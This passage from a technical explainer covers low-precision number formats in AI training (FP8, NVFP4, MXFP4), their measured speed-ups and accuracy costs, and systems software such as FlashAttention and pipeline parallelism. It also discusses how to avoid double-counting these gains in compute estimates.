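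Numbers stored in fewer bits also use less memory. Most of the memory in training often goes to activations, the intermediate results that the chip saves during the forward pass and reuses in the backward pass. Storing them in half as many bits can roughly halve total memory use.

### A training step in mixed precision

In mixed-precision training, the chip does most multiplications in a low-bit format and keeps sensitive quantities in a higher one. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, worked out the method for FP16 at Baidu and Nvidia. Later recipes for 8 and 4 bits keep the same outline:

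1. The optimiser holds a master copy of every weight (the parameters in the model's matrices) in FP32.
2. Software scales the weights and activations if the format requires it, then rounds them to the low-bit format.
3. The chip multiplies the low-bit matrices and adds up the products in higher precision.
4. It undoes the scaling and passes the result on in BF16 or FP32.
5. In the backward pass, it does the same for each layer's other two multiplications, which carry the error back and produce the gradients of the weights.
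6. The optimiser uses those gradients to update the FP32 master weights, and the next step starts from a newly rounded copy.

These three multiplications account for the 6 in the 6ND rule, so doing all of them in low precision can speed up nearly all of the counted work.

The master copy is necessary because training adds many tiny changes to much larger weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and every step should add 0.0001. The next FP16 number after 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1. After a thousand steps, the weight would reach 1.1 in FP32 but still be 1 in FP16. An FP16 update can be lost to rounding once the weight is about 2,048 times larger than the update. In BF16 a ratio of about 256 is enough, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends FP32 master weights there too, especially for long runs. When Narang and colleagues updated a Mandarin speech-recognition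 model directly in FP16, it lost 80% of its accuracy relative to the FP32 version, but with a master copy it matched FP32.

Gradients can also become zero before they reach the optimiser. FP16 has no numbers between zero and 6 × 10⁻⁸, and about 5% of the weight gradients in the speech model were smaller than that. Loss scaling addresses this by multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant and brings small ones into FP16's range. The software then divides the gradients by the constant before the update.

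One of the object detectors that Narang and colleagues tested failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling. With a scaling factor of only 8, it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Many systems now adjust the factor automatically. If a gradient overflows, they skip that update and lower the factor, and after enough steps without an overflow they raise it again. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that BF16 does not need loss scaling because its range is as wide as FP32's.

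FP8 has such a narrow range that one scaling factor for the whole model is often not enough. Micikevicius and colleagues instead give each tensor (a matrix or other array of numbers) its own factor, chosen to bring the tensor's largest value near the top of the FP8 range. Overflows would be so frequent that skipping an update each time would be impractical, so they replace any value that is too large with the largest one FP8 can represent.

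### How one outlier spoils a scale

When many numbers share a scale, the largest one determines how coarsely the chip rounds the others. The table shows four numbers rounded to the 4-bit values using different scales.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Scale of 0.1, which maps 0.60 to 6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Scale of 0.125, the next power of two | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
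| Scale of 3, needed if the block also contains 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a weakness of MXFP4. Its scale can't be exactly 0.1, so the largest number in the block loses a sixth of its value. In the last row, a single outlier makes every other number in the block round to zero. This happens to any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its block, because the smallest 4-bit value above zero is 0.5, and anything under half of that rounds to zero.

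E4M3 has a much wider range. A number becomes zero only if it is less than about 1/460,000 of the largest, although numbers below about 1/29,000 of the largest lose precision.

Smaller blocks limit how many numbers an outlier affects. With one scale per tensor, an outlier affects every other number in the tensor, whereas in an NVFP4 block it affects only 15 others. However, smaller blocks require more scales to compute, store and apply.

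### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

The FP8 experiments of 2022 were simulations. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded the inputs to FP8 but did the arithmetic in 16 bits, so they tested the effect of rounding but not real 8-bit hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large mixture-of-experts model with actual FP8 multiplication. According to DeepSeek's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training.

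| Part of training | Precision in DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| All three multiplications in linear layers | E4M3 |
| Scales for activations | One per 128 numbers from the same token |
| Scales for weights | One per 128 × 128 block |
| Embeddings, output head, expert selection, normalisation, attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and accumulated weight gradients | FP32 |
| The optimiser's running averages of gradients | BF16 |
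| Most activations saved for the backward pass | FP8 |

Because each small block has its own scale, DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients as well, gaining a mantissa bit over E5M2.

DeepSeek also ran into a hardware problem that had not shown up in the simulations. On the Nvidia H800 chips it used, the matrix units kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To fix this, DeepSeek moved the partial sum to ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products. Those units can apply the block scales at the same time, so the two fixes share much of their overhead.

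DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion trained on about 0.9 trillion. In both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. When it made each 128 × 128 block of activation gradients share a single scale, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that its loss grew instead of falling. DeepSeek suspects that these gradients vary too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a scale.

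*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the need for this elaborate recipe suggests earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. It also argues that developers should test each new method against BF16 on more than the usual models and settings. DeepSeek compared two sizes of one model family, so its results do not settle that concern.

The 2022 simulations do cover a wide range of sizes. Micikevicius and colleagues report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

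| GPT model | 16-bit perplexity | FP8 perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters | 19.14 | 19.24 | 0.18% |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 | 0.16% |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 | 0.20% |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 | 0.21% |
| 175 billion, three quarters through training | 6.65 | 6.68 | 0.24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Micikevicius and colleagues attribute the differences to random variation between runs, but FP8 did slightly worse in all five cases, which suggests a small real penalty. The penalty does not clearly grow as model size increases a thousandfold, since rounding in the published figures is enough to explain the apparent rise.

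### Lost bits as lost parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, offer a way to convert rounding error into compute. They trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that a low-precision model behaves like a full-precision model with fewer parameters. If the model stores weights, activations and attention values in $P$ bits, its effective number of parameters is

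$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \prod_{i}\left(1 - e^{\,n_i - P/\gamma_i}\right)$$

The product has one factor for each of the three kinds of number, and $\gamma_i$ and $n_i$ are fitted constants. $N_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $N$ in the scaling law.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits, so a fixed budget buys twice as much training in 8 bits as in 16. The compute-equivalent gain is then the saving in cost multiplied by the fraction of parameters that remain effective. With their fitted constants, the formula gives:

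| Bits | Effective parameters | Saving in cost | Compute-equivalent gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 8 | 83% | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| 7 | 74% | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| 6 | 61% | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| 4 | 19% | 4.0× | 0.8× |

On these figures, 8-bit training delivers most of its theoretical doubling, while 4-bit training is worse than 16-bit training. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the best precision is 7 to 8 bits at any compute budget if developers can choose the model size freely. If the size is fixed and developers keep adding data, the best precision rises slowly with compute.

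The numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. The formula comes from models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained using integers instead of floating-point numbers and with rounding only in the forward pass. It also fitted well when checked on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the set-up.

The optimal precision also depends on the rounding method. *QuEST* (2025) fits a similar law to models trained with a better method and finds that 4 bits beats every higher precision. Better software moved the optimum without any change in the format, so part of the gain from low-bit formats should be credited to algorithms.

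### Pretraining in 4 bits

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the longest 4-bit run anyone had published. Its method adds four techniques to the format:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the model, stay in BF16.
- Before computing the weight gradients, software replaces each group of 16 input numbers with sums and differences of all 16. A lone value of 16 among zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which are easy to represent. Software transforms both inputs in the same way, so the effects cancel in the product.
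- Weights share scales in 16 × 16 squares. The backward pass uses the same matrix turned on its side, and with square blocks the weights round to the same values in both directions.
- Gradients round at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.3 becomes 2 with a probability of 70% and 3 with a probability of 30%, so the average is correct. Rounding to the nearest value would always give 2, and such errors can build up over many steps.

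Removing any of these made the loss worse, and training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits.

For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss was within 1% of that of an otherwise identical model trained in FP8. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% during the last fifth, when Nvidia gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each update). Test scores were nearly the same except in coding. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the 4-bit model got 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. In coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects noise in the tests. Because the comparison was with FP8, the gap to BF16 may be a little larger.

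Nvidia also compared both 4-bit formats with BF16 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens. NVFP4 ended about 1.5% behind BF16, and MXFP4 about 2.5% behind. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4.

Work in 2026 has narrowed the gap with BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduces it from 0.94% to 0.59% by compensating for outliers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though one trained on only 60 billion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several methods and trains on a trillion tokens. The resulting loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With Nvidia's 2025 method, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively.

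Closing a 1% gap in loss takes a lot of extra compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. There are two rough ways to estimate how much. One uses the slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured, with loss proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. The other assumes that closing each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, as in Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats.

| Comparison with BF16 | Gap in loss | Extra compute, from Kaplan's slope | Extra tokens, at Nvidia's rate |
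|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, DeepSeek's test models | 0.25% | 5% | 8% |
| NVFP4, 30-billion-parameter model | 0.81% | 18% | 28% |
| NVFP4, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.2% | 27% | 45% |

Kaplan's slope comes from much smaller models, and Nvidia's rate comes from one model at one scale. Still, both imply a penalty several times higher for 4 bits than for FP8. A run that captured most of the fourfold increase in peak speed would easily make up for that penalty. But *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter model, reports a speed-up of only about 20% over BF16 for the whole training process, and a 1% gap in loss could cancel that.

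Developers can avoid much of the penalty by finishing training in higher precision. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls reduces the penalty. Dory's developers used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the remaining 1.5 trillion.

### Whether the penalty grows with scale

The best direct evidence on how model size affects 4-bit training is *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which fits scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 324 million parameters. The gap between 4-bit training and BF16 shrank as compute grew, but longer runs with larger models, up to 124 billion parameters, still showed a measurable gap.

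Even if low precision raises loss by less in larger models, offsetting that increase can take the same proportion of extra compute. In the formula of Kumar and colleagues, low precision removes a fixed fraction of the effective parameters at every model size. The resulting increase in loss shrinks as models grow, because parameters then matter less to the loss, but the developer still needs a model larger by the same factor to make up for it.

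Training for longer may be riskier than training larger models. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training looked stable at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of their methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often led early on. Short experiments can therefore miss problems that matter in a run of many trillions of tokens.

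Dory is a partial counterexample, because its developers kept the first and last layers in 4 bits for 4.5 trillion tokens and training did not diverge. Its architecture repeatedly rescales the model's internal values to a standard size, which may have kept outliers small. Dory is also half the size of the model that diverged.

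## How much speed the changes of number format have added

Training in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the peak speed of chips such as the H100, but whole training runs usually become only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Going from 8 bits to 4 adds less. A new format takes about four years to become standard, so the gain averages roughly 5% to 10% a year.

### Peak speeds on the same chip

Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study compared each chip's peak speed in newer formats with its speed in FP32. On average, chips were about 8 times as fast with FP16 on matrix units and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers (INT8). On the H100, the ratios were 15 and 30. FP32 speed takes 2.3 years to double, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at a fixed format. The averages come from small samples, and Epoch left out chips that were no faster in the lower-precision format.

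Much of this gain comes from matrix units rather than from using fewer bits. The FP32 figure is for ordinary arithmetic units, while the others are for matrix units. TF32, a 19-bit Nvidia format that also runs on matrix units, helps separate the two effects. On the H100, TF32 is about 7 times as fast as FP32. FP16 doubles that speed, and 8-bit formats double it again. On a log scale, those two doublings make up about two fifths of the thirtyfold gain. Most of the rest comes from the matrix units, although TF32 also has a shorter mantissa than FP32.

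The table shows peak speeds for three generations of Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations a second, from *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | not supported |
| B200 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Halving the number of bits doubles the speed of the H100 and the B200. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 multiplies speed by 4.4, and Nvidia's specifications show the same ratio. FP8 uses 8 bits on both Rubin and the B200, so the larger gain must come from Rubin's design. Moving from a B200 to a Rubin chip multiplies peak speed by 1.8 in BF16 and by 3.9 in FP8.

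### Why doubling the peak does not halve training time

A new format speeds up only the multiplications that use it. If they take up a share $p$ of each training step and become $s$ times as fast, the speed-up for the whole step is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of step time in these multiplications | Multiplications 2× as fast | 4× as fast | Infinitely fast |
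|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.54× | 2.11× | 3.33× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.60× | 2.00× |
| 25% | 1.14× | 1.23× | 1.33× |

Each further doubling helps less, because the multiplications have already shrunk to a smaller part of the step.

*LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) reports an example from training a robot-control model on eight GPUs. FP8 made the main multiplications 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast but sped up training as a whole by only 13%. By the formula, those multiplications must have taken about a quarter of the original step time.

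Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, measured where the rest of the time goes. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and NVFP4 made training 1.85 times as fast as BF16. Adding up their timings for the forward and backward passes gives this breakdown of the 4-bit run:

| Work | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Multiplications in 4 bits | 22% |
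| Scaling and rounding numbers to 4 bits | 13% |
| Attention | 20% |
| Output layer | 15% |
| Normalisation | 14% |
| Everything else | 16% |

Preparing the numbers took more than half as long as multiplying them. If the 4-bit multiplications took no time, this run would still be only 1.28 times as fast as it is now. Larger models spend more of their time in large matrix multiplications, so lower precision can speed them up more. On a server with eight B200s, Panferov and colleagues measured speed-ups over BF16 of 1.48 times for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times for one with 11 billion. The B200's peak speed in 4 bits is about four times its peak speed in 16 bits.

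Developers could speed up more of the training step by moving attention to low precision, but accuracy has been the obstacle. Halving the time attention takes in the breakdown above would make the run 1.11 times as fast. Tang and colleagues found that a common shortcut in the backward pass of attention becomes inaccurate in FP8. The damage was modest in a model with 569 million parameters but severe in models with 1.67 billion and 5.29 billion. Their corrected method matched the 16-bit results.

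Formats with fewer bits also save time outside the multiplications. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training library, reports that FP8 frees about 16 gigabytes of activation memory per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3. With more free memory, a developer can process larger batches or recompute fewer activations. FP8 also reduces the time GPUs spend exchanging parameters.

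### Measured speed-ups in 8 bits

The translation company DeepL, which has 544 H100s, reports one of the largest gains from FP8. Switching to FP8 raised its training throughput from 44.6% to 67% of the chips' BF16 peak, making training 1.5 times as fast. Some of this gain may come from DeepL's work with Nvidia to tune the FP8 code. According to Tang and colleagues, FP8 makes matrix multiplications in Nvidia's own library about 1.7 times as fast on this generation of chips. For that speedup to explain the whole gain, multiplications would have to have taken up about four fifths of the time in each of DeepL's original training steps.

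Nvidia published a comparison of BF16, FP8, MXFP8 (the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4) and NVFP4 using Llama 3 8B on B200s. Nvidia sells the chips, so independent results are a useful check. The developers of PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, report similar or smaller gains. *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* reports their largest test, which used 1,856 B200s.

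| Source | Model | Chip | Format | Speed-up over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | DeepL's own | H100 | FP8 | 1.50× |
| Nvidia | Llama 3 8B | B200 | FP8 | 1.33× |
| Nvidia | Llama 3 8B | B200 | MXFP8 | 1.32× |
| PyTorch | Llama 4 Scout | GB200 | MXFP8 | 1.30× |
| PyTorch | Llama 3 70B | B200 | MXFP8 | 1.22–1.28× |
| PyTorch | Llama 3 8B | AMD | FP8 | 1.10–1.15× |

Some larger reported gains combine a change of format with other improvements, so they don't show how much the format contributed by itself. PyTorch reports a gain of up to 41% for DeepSeek-V3, but that test also used a faster method of communication between chips. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sped up its training by a factor of 1.5 on Blackwell chips by moving to MXFP8 and rewriting its mixture-of-experts code from scratch.

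Gains can be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), MXFP8 raised overall throughput by 12%. Generating answers became 31% faster, but updating the model became only 10% faster, and one phase stayed in BF16. These smaller gains matter more as developers put a larger share of their training compute into post-training.

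### Measured speed-ups in 4 bits

In Nvidia's comparison, NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast as BF16 and 1.20 times as fast as FP8. These results are close to the speedups over BF16 that Amdahl's law predicts if multiplications take half of each training step, which are 1.33 for 8-bit formats and 1.60 for 4-bit formats. The match is partly luck, because in the 4-bit run Nvidia also doubled the batch on each chip and kept the last four layers in BF16.

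Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, independently tested Nvidia's NVFP4 code on an 8-billion-parameter model and measured a speed-up of 1.47 times. Hu's own MXFP4 code, which combines rounding with neighbouring steps so that the chip accesses memory less often, was twice as fast as BF16. But the BF16 run used smaller batches on each chip and recomputed more of its activations, so a better-tuned BF16 run might have narrowed the gap.

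Raw speed also overstates the benefit if the 4-bit model ends with a higher loss. The slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to make up the difference. Dividing each speed-up by that extra compute gives the net gain. The last row comes from *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which compares NVFP4 and BF16 training on 64 GPUs over 100 billion tokens.

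| 4-bit run | Speed-up | Loss above BF16 | Extra compute to catch up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Nvidia's NVFP4 code, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 19% | 1.21× |
| Hu, Nvidia's NVFP4 code in all blocks | 1.47× | 1.34% | 31% | 1.13× |
| Hu, MXFP4 with outliers spread out before rounding | 1.98× | 2.11% | 52% | 1.30× |
| Hu, MXFP4 without that step | 2.01× | 6.53% | 254% | 0.57× |
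| *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* | 1.11× | 2.24% | 56% | 0.71× |

The fastest run does worst on this measure. The net gains are rough estimates, and Hu ran each method only once, for 160 billion tokens. Hu's slower MXFP4 method even had a slightly lower loss than BF16 on a separate sample of text. But the results suggest that 4-bit training has so far gained much less than the fourfold increase in peak speed, and that a poorly designed method can lose more than it gains.

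### How quickly developers adopt a format

Some developers keep using older formats after a chip supports a new one. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) starts from 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A script searched technical reports and published code for terms such as "fp16", and a language model used the surrounding text to identify the training format. This method identified the format for 272 models. Epoch checked it against 194 labels its staff had assigned by hand and found eight errors. Trends were very similar in a larger collection that included less notable models.

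FP16 and BF16 each gained some users within two years, reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, Epoch expects it to be standard by around 2028.

The study may date adoption by frontier models too late. Early adopters were often among the top tenth of models by training compute, but many of the best-known recent models are missing because their developers published too little. Epoch also counts every model equally. If the largest runs switch first, most of the world's training compute could be using a new format before most models do.

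Evidence from 2026 shows a transition under way from BF16 to lower-precision formats. According to Tang and colleagues, the developers of Ling-1T, another large Chinese model, followed DeepSeek-V3 in using FP8 for linear layers. The developers of Kimi K3 used MXFP4 for some weights, but only in post-training. The paper on Nvidia's Megatron Core still calls BF16 standard practice, although it considers FP8 essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), from the same month, calls low precision a standard technique.

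Evidence of 4-bit pretraining by large developers is weaker. *Practical FP4 Training* mentions rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B in 4 bits, but it found no public documentation. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that most of that model's expert weights are in FP4 and most of the others in FP8. These are the formats of the released weights, and they may differ from those used in training because developers can convert a model to fewer bits afterwards.

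### What a change of format adds each year

To compare a one-time gain with a yearly trend, one can spread the gain over the time developers take to adopt the format. A gain by a factor of $G$ over four years averages a factor of $G^{1/4}$ a year.

| Change | Total gain | Average yearly gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits, peak speed | 2.00× | 1.19× |
| 16 to 8 bits, DeepL's training | 1.50× | 1.11× |
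| 16 to 8 bits, Nvidia's comparison | 1.33× | 1.07× |
| 8 to 4 bits, Nvidia's comparison | 1.20× | 1.05× |

The average describes the industry as a whole, since a single developer gets the whole gain at once when it changes format. DeepL's training became 1.5 times as fast when it switched to FP8, and it cannot get the same gain from FP8 again. In another set-up, DeepL raised training performance by a further 25% over 15 months, but by tuning its software.

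Gains from using fewer bits must eventually end. After 4 bits, developers can halve the width only twice more before they reach one bit per number. Loss of accuracy may stop them sooner, since a 2-bit format has only four possible values. Each halving also adds less speed than the one before, because it speeds up only part of the training step (Amdahl's law). If multiplications take half of a 16-bit step and double in speed with each halving, going to 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits speeds up training by 1.33, 1.20, 1.11 and 1.06 times respectively, for a combined gain of less than 2 times. A chip like Rubin can make low-precision multiplication faster still, but the combined gain in this example would stay below 2 times unless the other half of the step also got faster.

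### Where to count the gain

The format gain appears in a different place depending on what an analyst measures.

| Measurement | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|
| Operations counted with the 6ND rule | Nowhere, if the model and data stay the same |
| Peak FLOP/s in the new format | Chip speed |
| Utilisation relative to the old format's peak | Utilisation |
| Peak operations multiplied by bits per number | Nowhere, if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed |

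Mixing these measures can count the same gain twice, and DeepL's figures show how. The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second per chip.

| Calculation | Peak | Utilisation | Achieved speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 training | 990 | 44.6% | 442 | |
| FP8 training, relative to the BF16 peak | 990 | 67% | 663 | 1.5× |
| FP8 training, relative to the FP8 peak | 1,980 | 33.5% | 663 | 1.5× |
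| Double count | 1,980 | 67% | 1,327 | 3.0× |

The last row combines the FP8 peak with a utilisation figure that DeepL calculated from the BF16 peak. Both need to be based on the same format. The simplest correction is to enter the BF16 peak of 990, a format speed-up of 1.5 and the original utilisation of 44.6% in the identity for effective compute. The format term then includes only the speed that FP8 actually added, and later changes in utilisation reflect other improvements.

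When the chip and format change together, the gain is harder to divide between them. Going from an H100 in BF16 to a Rubin chip in FP8 raises peak speed 17.7 times. If the chip changes first, the chip contributes a factor of 4.0 and the format 4.4, but if the format changes first, the chip contributes 8.8 and the format 2.0. Both splits are correct, because the speedup from FP8 depends on the chip. Averaging them on a log scale gives about 6 for the chip and 3 for the format. The 17.7 already includes the gain from FP8, so multiplying it by another factor for the format would count that gain twice.

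Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar multiplies peak speed by the number of bits, which removes the gain from changing format on older chips. The H100's weighted speed is about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). Rubin's is 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 or NVFP4, so part of the format gain remains.

This may already affect Epoch's figures. Epoch puts the performance of the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, at roughly 200 times that of the P100, but the ratio of their best 16-bit speeds is 119. Tang and colleagues put Blackwell Ultra's NVFP4 speed at three times its FP8 speed. If FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 on this chip, using the 4-bit peak would raise the ratio to about 180. Epoch therefore probably used the 4-bit peak, and some of the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar may come from the change in number format.

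Published growth in training compute can also include the speed gained from FP8, because developers can use the time it saves to train on more tokens. In that case, multiplying the four- to fivefold yearly growth at the frontier by another 1.1 for better formats would count the extra operations twice.

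## Speed gained from systems software

Engineers can also speed up training without changing the model, the data or the number format, by writing software that keeps each chip's arithmetic units busy. Such software has cut the cost of training a small model by a factor of perhaps two to five since 2019, though the evidence is rough. It has also allowed developers to train models that would not fit on older systems. But utilisation in large training runs has shown no upward trend since 2022.

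### Measuring utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares how fast a run processes tokens with how fast it would if every chip worked at peak speed:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

Training Llama 3.1 405B takes 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion, FLOP per token by the 6ND rule. Meta's 16,384 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, enough for 6.7 million tokens a second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this cluster ran at 41% utilisation, so it must have processed about 2.7 million tokens a second.

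Published utilisation figures differ in which operations they include. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the definition Google used for its PaLM model, which adds a term for attention to the $6N$. That term makes up 22% of the total in the 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. Leaving it out would lower a reported utilisation of 45% to 35%, with no change in speed.

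Most definitions of utilisation leave out operations that a chip repeats to save memory, because repeating them does not train the model any further. Hu divides the speed of 4-bit runs by the peak 16-bit speed, so the result could in principle exceed 100%.

### Fused kernels and FlashAttention

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs to carry out an operation. It loads numbers from main memory, calculates, and writes the results back. Suppose a layer multiplies every number in a list by a constant, adds another constant and sets negative results to zero. If each step has its own kernel, the GPU reads and writes the whole list three times. A fused kernel, which does all three steps, reads and writes the list once, cutting memory traffic by two thirds. The arithmetic is the same, but memory traffic takes up nearly all the time in simple steps like these, so the fused kernel takes about a third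 as long as the three kernels together.

Attention gains more from this than most operations do. It scores every token against every other token, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax), and uses those weights to average vectors that represent the tokens. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

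*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of GPT-2 with 16 heads on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. At that size, one layer has about 1.07 billion attention scores, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Standard code writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back too. The A100's on-chip memory is about ten times as fast as its main memory but holds only about 20 megabytes.

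FlashAttention never writes the full matrix of scores to main memory. For a token whose scores are $s_j$, attention computes

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $v_j$ are the vectors to be averaged. Both sums can be built up a block at a time:

1. The kernel loads a small block of tokens into on-chip memory.
2. It calculates the scores for that block and adds their contributions to the two running sums.
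3. It discards the scores and moves to the next block.
4. After the last block, it divides one sum by the other.

Large scores would make the exponentials overflow, so the kernel subtracts the largest score seen so far from each score. If the largest score was 3 and a new block contains a 5, the kernel multiplies the old sums by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, to put them on the new scale. The result matches that of standard attention, apart from rounding.

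The backward pass needs the scores again. FlashAttention recalculates them in blocks instead of storing them, which adds operations but still saves time. Dao and colleagues measured both passes together on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| Memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 times less |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times faster |

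How much new software speeds up a whole training run depends on the code it replaces. FlashAttention trained GPT-2 three times as fast as widely used code, but it trained BERT-large only 15% faster than the existing record. The record-holders had already tuned their code, and BERT's texts were half as long as GPT-2's.

Engineers also have to redo some of this work for each generation of chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention's block sizes depend on the size of on-chip memory, and that the 8-bit speed-ups in its third version do not work on the A100.

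### Spreading a run over thousands of chips

Large models need many chips, and developers combine several ways of dividing the work among them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the first three in the table, and Meta added the fourth for Llama 3.

| Method | What developers divide | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of training text | Gradients, after each step |
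| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Activations, between one group of layers and the next |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Context parallelism | Long texts | Parts of the attention calculation |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so Meta kept it within a single server. Meta used data parallelism across the slower network because chips can fetch the parameters in advance.

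Pipelines waste time because the last group of layers has nothing to do until the first has finished its part. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into $M$ micro-batches that follow one another through the pipeline. They can also give each chip $V$ smaller groups of layers instead of one large group. With $P$ chips in the pipeline, the ratio of idle time to working time is

$$\frac{P-1}{V \times M}$$

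With four chips, ten micro-batches and one group of layers per chip, the ratio is 30%. Two groups per chip halve it to 15%.

The formula may also explain why utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. When Meta went from about 8,000 GPUs to 16,000, it kept the total batch the same, so each pipeline had fewer tokens to process. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

Chips can hide much of their communication by sending one set of results while they calculate the next, but both jobs use the same hardware and can interfere with each other. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a normalisation kernel that took up so much of each chip that the communication kernels could not run alongside it. Normalisation is a minor part of the calculation, but replacing that kernel cut the time per training step by 10%, equivalent to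 raising utilisation from 19% to 21%.

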